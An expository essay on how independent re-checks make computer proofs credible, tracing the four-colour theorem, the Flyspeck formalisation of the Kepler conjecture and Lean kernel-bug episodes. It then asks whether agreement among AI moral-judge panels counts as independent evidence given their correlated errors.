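# Independent re-verification of computer proofs and agreement among AI moral judges

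## What makes a second check worth having?

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". He imagines someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by recalling a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein denies that this is a check, because the remembered page could confirm the departure time only if the memory were correct, and the person has no way to test that. He compares it to buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that the news in it is true.

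Wittgenstein used the newspaper example to discuss whether a person could fix the meaning of a word for a private sensation by memory alone, but it applies to most kinds of evidence. All the copies carry the same reporter's story. If the reporter misheard the size of a fine, every copy has the wrong figure, and the copies match just as well as they would if the figure were right. To check the story, a reader needs a source that would probably differ if the story were false, such as the court's record. A rival newspaper might do, but not if both papers printed the same agency report.

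A second check can expose faults only in the parts of the first check that it changes. A second copy of a newspaper, for example, may show a line that was smeared in the first, but it can't expose an error in the reporting. For fifty years, mathematicians have had to ask what a second check of a computer proof changes and what it leaves the same. The same question now arises with AI systems that people consult about right and wrong. If several of them give the same verdict, they may amount to several checks or only to one check repeated.

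### Computer proofs and proof assistants

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, but part of a computer-assisted proof can't be checked that way. Mathematicians show on paper that the theorem holds if every case on a long list comes out right, then write a program to check the cases. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem this way in 1976 (four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries are to differ). In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack equal balls. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, puts that proof at about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. Someone who follows every line of the 250 pages still has to trust the program and the machine that ran it.

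A proof assistant is software that reduces how much we have to trust. The user supplies a formal proof, which Hales (2026) describes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as a proof with every step checked, down to the rules of logic and the basic assumptions of mathematics. It must include even the cases that a paper would skip as "similar", so it has so many steps that in practice only a computer can check them. Proof assistants include Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), HOL Light, Isabelle and Lean.

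The kernel of such a system is the small part that accepts or rejects each step. The rest of the software can search, guess and contain bugs without letting a false theorem through, as long as the kernel is sound, because every step has to pass it. Designers therefore try to keep kernels small. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) reports that HOL Light's kernel has only several hundred lines of code, few enough for a determined sceptic to read.

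A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example. The code looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and every *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This slip would do little harm, because nobody could then produce a proof. A slip that made the theorem easier to prove than intended would be worse, because the kernel would correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

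### Running again, proving again, formalising

The easiest way to check a computer proof that someone doubts is to run the same program again, preferably on another machine. This can expose a hardware fault, a damaged file or a misreported result, but not a mistake in the program, because the program will give the same wrong answer every time.

Writing a new proof takes far more work, sometimes years, and changes far more. The new authors draw up their own list of cases and write their own code, so there is no particular reason for a mistake in the old list or code to recur. It can still recur if they borrow a method or an intermediate result that was wrong.

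Formalising an old proof is a different job from either. The outline of the argument stays, but a proof assistant now checks the details, so readers rely on a kernel that many people use for many theorems instead of a program written for one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this may not check the old proof, at least when an AI system does the translating. The translation can alter the argument unnoticed until the kernel accepts it, and they find such a mismatch between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The theorem still holds if its formal statement is right, but the written argument remains unchecked.

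A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, has been both re-run and separately checked. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, written with the AI model Claude, on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file, so the result did not come from one faulty computer. But they all relied on the same official Lean software, and a bug in its kernel would have affected every run, however many times the code was compiled. The communities therefore also ran the exported file through several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages. One of these, nanoda, got through the whole file in just under 28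 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two further tools confirmed something recompiling could not, that the theorem proved was the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand.

The worry about kernel bugs was not a theoretical one. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for halving and tripling numbers. An AI system had helped to produce it, Lean's kernel accepted it, and it was wrong. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, an account by Lean's creator, traces the failure to a check missing from the kernel. What makes the case instructive is how two other checkers fared:

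- The version of nanoda that Kumar used, a week old, accepted the false proof too. Its code did look at the spot the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug of its own, and the false proof happened to pass through both gaps.
- A checker called lean4lean had the very same bug as the kernel. Its author had ported that part of the code from the kernel.

At the point that mattered, lean4lean drew on the same source as the check it was meant to confirm, so its agreement added no independent evidence. The overlap with nanoda looks more like coincidence, although Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

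People who build proof assistants disagree about what this shows. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which a separate checker has caught an error that a kernel missed, and compares the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura thinks the episode supports separate checkers, because the false proof needed different bugs in two programs, and nanoda's had been fixed before anyone reported the kernel's. Paulson's record is hard to dispute, but it rests on few cases. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that very few such bugs had come to light before 2026, so separate checkers had little to catch. On balance de Moura's view seems stronger, though lean4lean shows that a second checker adds safety only where its author did not copy the first.

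Lean's developers now distribute a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a bug, so they also distribute con-ron, which uses the same method but is written in another programming language with another compiler. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) argues that the same bug is very unlikely to be in both compilers. The developers deliberately kept the method and changed the compiler, because the proof covers only the method.

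### Independent and correlated errors

In this section, a judge can be a program, a person or an AI system. To corroborate a conclusion is to raise its probability when it already has some support. Two judges have independent errors if, once the true answer is fixed, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. The definition fixes the true answer because judges can agree often without sharing errors. Two good thermometers agree nearly all the time because both respond to the temperature. Their errors are still independent if, on a day when one reads two degrees too high, the other is no more likely than usual to read too high.

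Judges' errors are correlated when they are wrong on the same questions more often than they would be if their errors were independent. This often happens because a common source influences several judges, and its faults appear in all of them. The reporter's notes and the ported code in lean4lean are examples of such sources. Correlation comes in degrees, so a second judge who shares some of the first judge's faults may still be worth asking.

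Measuring correlated error requires a set of trusted correct answers. Without one, an observer can see that two judges agree but not whether they agree because both are right. Something like such a set was available in July 2026, when Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz "disproof" to a short proof of a plainly false statement, making it clear that the checkers that accepted it had made a mistake.

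### AI systems as moral judges

The AI judges are language models, which developers train in two stages. In the first, developers feed the model a vast amount of writing from websites, books and computer code, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it has no settled way of answering a question. It develops one in the second stage, called post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have it write its own, score those with the help of people or other models, and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. How a model handles a moral question, including whether it takes a position or hedges, depends a good deal on this stage.

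An AI moral judge is an AI system that someone asks whether an act, rule or policy is right or wrong. For example, a user might describe a nurse who lies to a dying patient to spare him bad news, ask whether the lie was wrong, and take the yes or no answer as the system's verdict. A panel is several AI systems that each answer the same question without seeing the others' answers.

It is easy to send the same question to several AI systems separately, but this does not make their errors independent. The systems may have learned from many of the same web pages, and their developers may have rewarded the same sort of answer. If a moral mistake is common in the writing they all learned from, each system can repeat it without any contact with the others, just as newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency can all print its error.

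### The argument from agreement

The comparison between computer proofs and moral verdicts has become topical because people now accept large pieces of AI mathematics once machines have checked them. Examples are the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, and an earlier formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales notes ran to 13 million lines of Lean and took Anthropic's AI eleven days. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems", and it is natural to wonder whether we should also believe AI systems on other subjects when they agree with one another.

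Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Separate checks made computer proofs credible, even though nobody could check those proofs by hand.
2. Several AI systems can separately judge a moral question.
3. So, when the systems agree, their agreement should make the verdict credible.

Premise 1 is a claim about history, so testing it involves asking how mathematicians came to trust the four-colour theorem and what each new piece of work on it changed. Another test is whether using more than one proof assistant in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture made the result more reliable.

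Premise 2 depends on what "separately" means. If it means only that the systems do not confer, the premise is true but supports very little. The argument also requires the systems to be reasonably free of shared faults. Researchers can measure whether different AI systems make the same mistakes, at least on questions with known answers. If the systems do share moral errors, finding or reducing those errors might still rescue the premise.

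Step 3 depends on more than the two premises. It applies only where AI systems agree on moral questions, and surveys of their answers have to establish how far they do. It also assumes that one more agreeing judge adds a worthwhile amount of support, which depends on how correlated the judges' errors are. Finally, it assumes that agreement is a sign of moral truth. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can at least say what a panel would be right or wrong about. Philosophers who reject moral realism have to explain what, if anything, the agreement would be evidence for.

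## How did the four-colour theorem come to be trusted?

In 1852, Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England when he noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours, as Thomas recounts in the 1998 survey *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Guthrie asked his brother whether the same was true of every map, and his brother passed the question to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. (Countries count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, not just a point, and each country must be in one piece.) The question stayed open for 124 years, and for eleven of them there was a published proof containing a mistake that nobody had pointed out.

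### Kempe's proof and its missing case

Alfred Kempe published that proof in 1879. He argued by contradiction, assuming that some maps need five colours and considering one with the fewest countries, the smallest counterexample. Every map with fewer countries can be coloured with four colours. So if a four-colouring of some smaller map can always be turned into a four-colouring of this one, the counterexample can't exist.

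Kempe first showed that the counterexample must contain a country with at most five sides. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner. Wilson, in a history of the problem, credits Arthur Cayley with a simple argument for this. In such a map, let N be the number of corners, E the number of borders and F the number of countries, counting the outside as one. Euler's formula gives N − E + F = 2. Each corner is the end of three borders and each border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. Together these give 2E/F = 6 − 12/F. This is the average number of sides per country, and it is less than six, so some country must have five sides or fewer.

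Kempe then removed that country, coloured the smaller map and tried to put the country back. If it has two or three neighbours, a colour is free for it. Four neighbours may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. In that case, Kempe recoloured part of the map. He started from the red neighbour and collected every red or blue country connected to it through other red and blue ones, a group now called a Kempe chain. If the chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it keeps the colouring valid and turns the red neighbour blue, which frees red. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of green and yellow countries that starts at the green neighbour then can't reach the yellow one, so swapping its colours frees green.

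With five neighbours, one colour appears twice and Kempe needed two swaps in a row. Either swap works on its own, but the first changes the colours of many countries, so it can alter the chain that the second relied on. Kempe's list of cases omitted this possibility, as Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890.

The theorem was true, which may be part of the reason Kempe's proof lasted. A reader who expects a result to hold and sees nothing odd in the argument may accept it without rechecking the pentagon case. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, and Petersen found a gap in it in 1891. According to *The Four Color Theorem*, a blog post by the computer scientist Lipton (2009), Tait had wrongly assumed that maps of a certain kind always have a tour that visits every corner once. So for most of the 1880s, two published proofs supported the theorem, each with a different mistake.

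### Replacing the pentagon

Heawood had refuted Kempe's proof, but its plan was still good. Kempe had listed four kinds of country (with two, three, four or five sides), and every map must contain at least one of them. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) describes this list as the first unavoidable set. A member of the set is reducible if it can't occur in the smallest counterexample. If every member is reducible, the theorem follows, because the smallest counterexample would have to contain one of them.

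Kempe's set fails only because of the pentagon, so later mathematicians replaced the pentagon with larger groups of countries, called configurations. A configuration specifies how adjoining countries fit together and how many sides each has, and a ring of other countries surrounds it. In 1913 George Birkhoff proved that a diamond of four pentagons, with a ring of six countries, is reducible. In 1922 Philip Franklin used Birkhoff's work to prove the theorem for maps with up to 25 countries.

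To prove that a configuration is reducible, mathematicians use Kempe's recolouring on a larger scale. Thomas works through an example with a ring of six countries. Removing the configuration from the smallest counterexample leaves a smaller map, which must have a four-colouring, and this puts some pattern of colours on the ring. If the pattern also fits a colouring of the countries inside, the whole map has a four-colouring, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five colours. Patterns that don't fit, such as 1-2-1-3-1-2 (with the colours numbered), need more work. For this pattern, the next step is to follow the chain of colours 1 and 4 that starts at the first country in the ring and runs through the map outside.

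- If the chain misses the third country, swap its colours. The ring now reads 4-2-1-3-1-2, or 4-2-1-3-4-2 if the chain includes the fifth country. Both patterns fit.
- If the chain includes the third country, it cuts the second off from the fourth and the sixth. Swap colours 2 and 3 in the chain that starts at the second country, and the ring reads 1-3-1-3-1-2, which fits.

Whatever the rest of the map looks like, then, the pattern 1-2-1-3-1-2 leads to a full colouring. If the same holds for every other pattern that doesn't fit at first, the configuration is called D-reducible. A program can check all the patterns, and for big configurations only a program can, because there are so many. A ring of 14 has almost 200,000, by Thomas's count. A more powerful test replaces the configuration with something smaller instead of just removing it. This test is also riskier, because the replacement may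 create a country that borders itself, which makes the map impossible to colour.

The proof must also show that the list of configurations is unavoidable. The usual method is discharging, which Heinrich Heesch invented. Each country starts with a charge of 10 × (6 − its number of sides), so a pentagon has 10, a hexagon 0 and a seven-sided country −10. By Euler's formula, the charges always add up to 120. Charge then moves between neighbours according to fixed rules that depend only on the countries nearby. This doesn't change the total, so at least one country must finish with a positive charge. Mathematicians then have to show that every neighbourhood that could leave its central country with a positive charge contains a configuration from the list.

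Those values come from the proof that Thomas and three colleagues published in 1997. Very large countries are easy in this proof. If no listed configuration is present, a country receives at most 5 units of charge from each neighbour. A country with *d* sides therefore ends with at most 10(6 − *d*) + 5*d* = 60 − 5*d*, which is zero or less when *d* is 12 or more. Countries with five or six sides are also easy, and most of the work is on countries with 7 to 11 sides.

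### A proof that few people read

Appel and Haken carried out this plan in 1976, using 1,476 configurations and 487 discharging rules by Thomas's count. They used about 1,200 hours of computer time to test the configurations for reducibility, and showed by hand that the set was unavoidable. In his 2005 report, *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier says that a billion cases were checked by computer and 10,000 by hand.

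Appel and Haken acknowledged in 1986 that their proof was hard to check. They wrote that a reader would face 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. They added that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail".

Some critics did not dispute the proof's correctness. Lipton recalls a Royal Society meeting in 2004 at which Paul Cohen and other eminent mathematicians argued against computer proofs, saying that a proof should give insight. Checking a proof again does not answer that objection. Other people did suspect mistakes, and the most thorough search Thomas knew of was Ulrich Schmidt's. In the year he had for his master's thesis, Schmidt checked about 40 per cent of the discharging part, the first of the proof's two parts. In his slides for *A New Proof of the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas notes that Schmidt and others found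 errors, which Appel and Haken then corrected. In 1989 Appel and Haken published a fuller version as a book, which is 741 pages long according to a talk abstract from Binghamton University.

Errors in the part that Schmidt read suggest that the rest contained errors too. How much they threatened the theorem depends on how easily they could be repaired. Lipton remembers Haken saying, before a lecture at Yale, that if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he could easily find another to replace it. If that was right, a wrong entry in the list would have made the written proof incorrect without giving much reason to doubt the theorem. Lipton was recalling a conversation from some thirty years earlier, though the successful repairs are consistent with his account. But Appel and Haken could only repair errors that somebody had found, and as far as Thomas knew, no outsider had worked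 through even half of the proof.

### A new proof instead of a check

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Thomas decided to convince themselves that the theorem was true. Their paper *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994, final version 1997) gives two reasons for doubting the existing proof. Nobody could check the computer part by hand, and they knew of nobody who had independently checked all of the manual part. The manual part worried them more because the problem had already attracted so many wrong proofs.

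Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas started to read Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up. Checking its configurations would have meant writing a lot of software and typing in descriptions of about 1,400 graphs, and that wasn't even the most controversial part of the proof. They decided it would be easier and more fun to work out their own proof, which took them a year.

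The new proof has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. It also avoids a problem that had caused Appel and Haken a lot of trouble, that a configuration may wrap around and meet itself. Using every method they knew for proving reducibility, the four mathematicians got the set down to 591, but some of those methods were slow or needed complicated arguments to make sure that no country ended up bordering itself. To leave readers less to take on trust, they accepted slightly more computation and settled for 633 configurations and replacements that erase at most four borders, for which this check is short.

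They treated the unavoidability part differently too. Their argument for countries with 7 to 11 sides is about 13,000 lines long, and they wrote it in a formal language. A person can check any one line, although many take some thought, and a computer can check all of them in about 20 minutes. Testing reducibility took about three hours on a workstation of the time. The team put the programs and data on the internet, and several people wrote their own versions:

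- Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the paper's referees, wrote new programs for both parts. He used Pascal where the original team had used C, ran his programs on two PCs with different processors, and found no discrepancies.
- Christopher Carl Heckman, a student of Thomas's, wrote another Pascal program for the unavoidability part.
- Tom Fowler, also Thomas's student, verified the reducibility part and extended it to prove a more general result.

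Lipton thinks the best way to be sure of a proof is to see people use it, generalise it and prove the result again, and Fowler's work is evidence of this kind. The 1997 proof also gives a practical method for colouring any map with four colours. Anyone can check a finished colouring by looking along the borders for matching colours, without knowing the proof, but each correct colouring confirms the theorem only for that map.

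The proof by Robertson and colleagues was only partly independent of Appel and Haken's. It used their strategy and their approach to reducibility, where Robertson and colleagues write that they did "exactly what A&H and several other authors did". Thomas sees an advantage in that, because earlier authors had done nearly the same computation and the team could compare certain intermediate numbers with theirs. The team had nothing to compare for the unavoidability part, because the approach was new. Someone who repeats a method can match the details and catch programming mistakes, but inherits any flaw in the method. A new method avoids inheriting such flaws, but leaves no earlier details to check against.

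A smaller problem was a possible mismatch between the printed proof and the program's input. The paper prints drawings of the 633 configurations, but the computer reads the configurations from a file. If the two differed, the program might be checking something other than what the reader sees. Robertson and colleagues therefore treated the file as the official list and the drawings as illustrations. One step of the proof still relied on people looking at the drawings, so they added code to check the file for that step too.

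### Could every computer make the same mistake?

Even a correct program can give a wrong answer if the hardware or compiler is faulty. Thomas admits that his team had not proved either one reliable. But he argues that the chance of the same error appearing on all runs, with every compiler and operating system they used, is "infinitesimally small compared to the likelihood of a human error" in checking as many cases. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) had already made the same argument in nearly the same words when they announced the proof in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*.

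Agreement between independent computers is good evidence against hardware and compiler errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a hardware fault has a one in a thousand chance of making a computer pass a bad configuration. If two computers' faults are independent, the chance that both pass it is one in a million. The team also used only whole-number arithmetic, which avoided rounding errors that could have affected many machines at once.

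The argument doesn't cover mistakes in the program itself, which every run repeats. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the code has a bug that lets a bad configuration through, a thousand runs on a thousand machines don't reduce it. Gonthier makes this objection in his 2008 article *Formal Proof*, where he calls repeated runs on the same input weak evidence because they cannot detect "the most common cause of 'computer' error: programmer error".

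Gonthier is right about what repeated runs can show, but Thomas had not relied on them alone. He concedes in the same passage that checking a program is much harder than checking a written proof of the same length. The 1996 announcement reports that the team used two independent programs for reducibility and compared their numbers, and Fijavž's programs shared no code with the team's. There was no reason to expect a typing error in the C code to recur in Fijavž's Pascal, although people who write programs separately sometimes go wrong at the same difficult point. All these programs were based on the same paper. If it had misstated the condition that a program should test, Fijavž could have programmed the wrong condition perfectly and found no discrepancies.

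### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, took on that last problem almost by accident. In 2000 he wanted to test how well the proof assistant Coq could handle a large computation, and he chose the reducibility program from the 1997 proof. With help from Benjamin Werner, he proved in Coq that such a program met its specification, but he still had to check that the specification was right. He concluded that the only way to do this was to formalise the whole theorem, and he had done so by 2005.

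Gonthier's proof still relies on a computer. He wrote a program to test reducibility and proved in Coq that whenever the program returns "true" for a configuration, that configuration is reducible in the mathematical sense. The proof for a single configuration is then only a few lines long. It cites this general result and has Coq run the program, which may work through 20 million cases. Readers no longer have to compare the code with the mathematics by eye, because Coq has checked the proof that connects them.

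Reducibility took Gonthier only a few months of part-time work, while the theory of maps took years. Mathematicians usually reason about maps with pictures, which Coq can't use. Gonthier replaced the pictures with a finite set of points and three rules for moving between them, one around a country, one around a corner and one across a border. Even facts that look obvious on paper were hard to prove this way, such as the fact that a flat map stays flat when cut in two along a loop.

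Formalisation also changed the argument in one place. Using a configuration's reducibility requires knowing how the configuration and its ring fit into the larger map. In 1997, Robertson and colleagues relied here on what they called a "folklore" theorem, and omitted its proof as "straightforward but lengthy". A Coq proof can't omit such a step. Gonthier proved a stronger fact, that the whole configuration, including its ring, is present in the map. This needed extra conditions on the countries in the ring, which his program confirms for each configuration.

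Gonthier at first proved the theorem only for his finite structures. He then realised that a sceptic would have to study some 5,000 lines of difficult definitions to be sure that the result was really the four-colour theorem, so he added a proof that connects these structures to regions of an ordinary plane. To know what Coq has proved in the 2008 version, a reader has to read about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines about the real numbers. Coq checks the rest of the proof, which was about 60,000 lines by the 2005 count.

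By Gonthier's account, the Coq proof removed the two weakest links, which were checking the combinatorial arguments by hand and checking by hand that special-purpose programs did what those arguments required. *A Formal Proof of R(4,5)=25* (2024) likewise states that readers no longer have to trust that the code matches the human argument. Readers of the four-colour proof still have to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq, the compiler that built Coq and the definitions in the statement. All of these except the definitions are general-purpose tools that people constantly test on other work. Coq can also write out the proof's logical steps for a separate program to check.

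Gonthier reused the list of 633 configurations and closely followed the 1997 search for unavoidability. His program tested the configurations itself, so if one had not been reducible, the program would have failed on it and produced no proof. This differs from the copying that made lean4lean worthless as a second check on the Collatz "disproof", because lean4lean's author had copied part of the checker rather than the material to be checked. A second check can safely borrow material from the first if it tests that material itself.

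*Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2025) raises the worry that all this may only have reduced the theorem to the claim that Coq has no bugs. Nobody can dismiss that worry after Lean's kernel accepted a false proof in July 2026, and Gonthier used only one proof assistant, whereas the team behind the formal Kepler proof used more than one. But the theorem does not depend on Coq alone, because the C and Pascal programs of the 1990s had confirmed the same 633 configurations without it. For the theorem to be false, those programs or the paper behind them would have to be wrong, and Coq would also have to have accepted a false proof.

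Gonthier's work settled doubts about the theorem, but not necessarily about Appel and Haken's 1976 proof. Paulson (2025), in *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle*, writes that it settled doubts about the proof, but Gonthier never put the proof's 1,476 configurations or 487 rules through Coq, and they could still contain mistakes. Gonthier himself thought that the second proof and the 1989 book had removed most doubts about the theorem before he started.

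### What later work has added

Mathematicians are still finding things to check fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (March 2026) gives a new proof that uses 8,202 configurations, all of them D-reducible. Robertson and colleagues had expected D-reducible configurations alone to be enough, but hadn't tried to find such a set. The new proof shows that a map contains many reducible configurations, in proportion to its size, or many obstructing loops of countries, or both. This makes much faster colouring possible.

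The new proof also depends on a property that earlier proofs did not deal with explicitly. It concerns cases in which two countries of a configuration share a border that the configuration doesn't specify. The 2026 team checked by computer that the 633 configurations from 1997 have this property too. If Gonthier's proof needed the property, Coq would not have accepted the proof without it.

New proofs are still unusual enough to make the news. Quanta Magazine reported one in September in *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). Every proof so far has needed a computer, and in November Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) reported that some experts still hope for a short one. Other mathematicians build on the theorem without rechecking its proof. In October, *The Borowiecki-Broere Generalized Total Coloring Conjecture for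 Planar Graphs* (2026) presented a result formalised in Lean with the four-colour theorem as an axiom, a statement Lean accepts without proof. This shows how much mathematicians now trust the theorem, but it isn't further evidence for it, because Lean would also have accepted a false axiom.

All these proofs and checks keep Kempe's basic plan, so none of them takes an entirely different approach to the theorem. That does little harm here, because the plan is short enough for a reader to follow in full and Gonthier checked it in Coq along with everything else. The lists and the code were too long for any reader to check, and later teams replaced them or proved them correct. The table shows what changed each time up to 2005.

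| Who checked | Configurations | Discharging rules | Code | Hardware | Logic | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,476 | 487 | Their own | IBM mainframe | Written proof | The plan from Kempe, Birkhoff and Heesch |
| Schmidt, master's thesis | Not checked | Partly checked | None | None | Same written proof | Everything; he read about 40% of the discharging part |
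| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633, newly chosen | 32, newly chosen | New, in C | Workstations | New written proof, partly in a formal language | The plan and the approach to reducibility |
| Fijavž, before the 1997 publication | Same 633 | Same 32 | New, in Pascal | Two PCs with different processors | Same written proof | The mathematics of the 1997 paper |
| Gonthier, 2005 | Same 633, tested again | From the 1997 proof | New, and proved correct | Standard computers | Coq | The plan, the list and the search for unavoidability |

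## Did using several proof assistants make the Kepler proof safer?

Gonthier used one proof assistant to check the four-colour theorem, while the team that formalised the Kepler conjecture used three. HOL Light and Isabelle checked different parts of the Kepler proof, and HOL Zero rechecked only one of those parts. Only one system checked the other part, so a fault in that system could have let an error go unnoticed.

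### The conjecture and the 1998 proof

In a booklet about snowflakes from 1611, Johannes Kepler asserted that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which soldiers piled cannonballs. That packing fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, made up of a long text and three computer programs. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, explain how the parts fit together:

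1. The text cuts space into cells, which reduces a question about infinitely many balls to a question about one ball and its near neighbours.
2. If the conjecture were false, some cluster of neighbours would fit together too tightly. The text represents such a cluster as a graph (points joined by lines) and shows that the graph would have to meet a long list of conditions. Graphs that meet them are called tame, and the first program lists them all.
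3. For each graph on the list, the second program shows that no real balls could form that arrangement. It uses linear programming, which can prove that a set of simple inequalities has no common solution.
4. The argument also needs nearly a thousand harder inequalities, which the third program proves. It calculates with ranges that are sure to contain the true number, such as 3.14 to 3.15 for π, so rounding can't lead to a wrong conclusion.

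The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. In 2003 they reported that they were "99% certain" it was sound but couldn't verify all the computer calculations, according to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the referees became exhausted and quit. The full proof, published in 2006, still had an error in its main estimate, the hardest part of the text. Hales and others later corrected the error, so the referees may still have been right about the theorem.

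### Which assistant did which part

Hales announced a project to formalise the proof in January 2003 and called it Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He expected it to take 20 years. The team finished on 10 August 2014, after about 20 person-years of work and half a million lines of code.

| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | Computing time | What people repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
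| Text | HOL Light | About 5 hours | Runs in HOL Light, and a replay in HOL Zero |
| 43,078 linear programs | HOL Light | About 15 hours | Runs in HOL Light |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor-hours | Runs in HOL Light |
| List of tame graphs | Isabelle | A few hours | Runs in Isabelle |

The proof is split across separate runs of two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. In one HOL Light session, the team proved that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. They proved the inequalities in other HOL Light sessions, run in parallel. They proved in Isabelle that the list is complete, but had no working tool to transfer that proof, so they translated the statement by hand and added it to HOL Light as an assumption.

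*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) attributes the use of several proof assistants to the size of the problem and the number of people involved, rather than to a wish to make the proof safer. It gives the "ultimate aim" as a proof within a single assistant. At that stage, the team also planned to use Coq for the inequalities.

Isabelle did have an advantage in speed for the tame graph search, which passed through about two billion graphs. It can turn a definition into an ordinary program, run the program and accept the result as a theorem, while HOL Light's kernel has to go through every logical step. But readers then have to trust the program's compiler as well as the kernel. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) shows the danger with a small test in Lean, which has a similar feature. The compiled program came from an outdated version of a definition,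 and Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction.

### Dividing a proof and repeating a check

Suppose that an assistant has a 1 per cent chance of letting a false step through in the work it checks, and that a fault in one assistant makes a fault in another no more likely. The risk then depends on how the team uses them:

- If one assistant checks the whole proof, the risk is 1 per cent.
- If two assistants check different parts, the proof is safe only when both work correctly. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the risk is about 2 per cent.
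- If two assistants both check the whole proof, a false step has to get past both. The chance of that is at most 0.01 × 0.01, so the risk is no more than 0.01 per cent.

On these numbers, dividing the proof doubled the risk, while checking all of it twice would have cut the risk to a hundredth of its original level. If the hand translation also had a 1 per cent chance of a harmful mistake, the risk for the divided proof would be almost 3 per cent.

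The true risks are probably much lower. HOL Light's kernel is tiny, many experts have examined it, and there is a formal proof that it works correctly. And if a step were false, the theorem would be unproved but could still be true. But even if each assistant's risk were one in a million, dividing the work between two of them would still double the risk.

If both assistants always failed together, the risk would be 1 per cent whether the proof was divided between them or each checked all of it. A divided proof would be slightly safer than if they failed independently, but a second check would add no protection. HOL Light and Isabelle use closely related logics, so they could share some faults, though nobody has found a flaw in the logic itself.

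### The link between Isabelle and HOL Light

Hales and colleagues call the hand translation their "single greatest vulnerability to error", and Hales later called it "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". A mistake in the translation would matter more in one direction than the other.

If the translator had left out one of the conditions for being tame, more graphs would count as tame in HOL Light than in Isabelle. The HOL Light proof would assume that the list contained all of them, although the Isabelle proof had shown this only for the narrower class, and the graph of a real counterexample could be missing from the list. Adding a condition would be less dangerous, because the HOL Light proof would assume less than had been proved in Isabelle. The team would have had to show that every counterexample met the extra condition, and would probably have noticed the problem when they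 couldn't.

Hales and colleagues point out that the translation was rote and involved no mathematical reasoning, and that both assistants read the list of graphs from the same file. An auditor can compare the two versions line by line, so the risk seems small.

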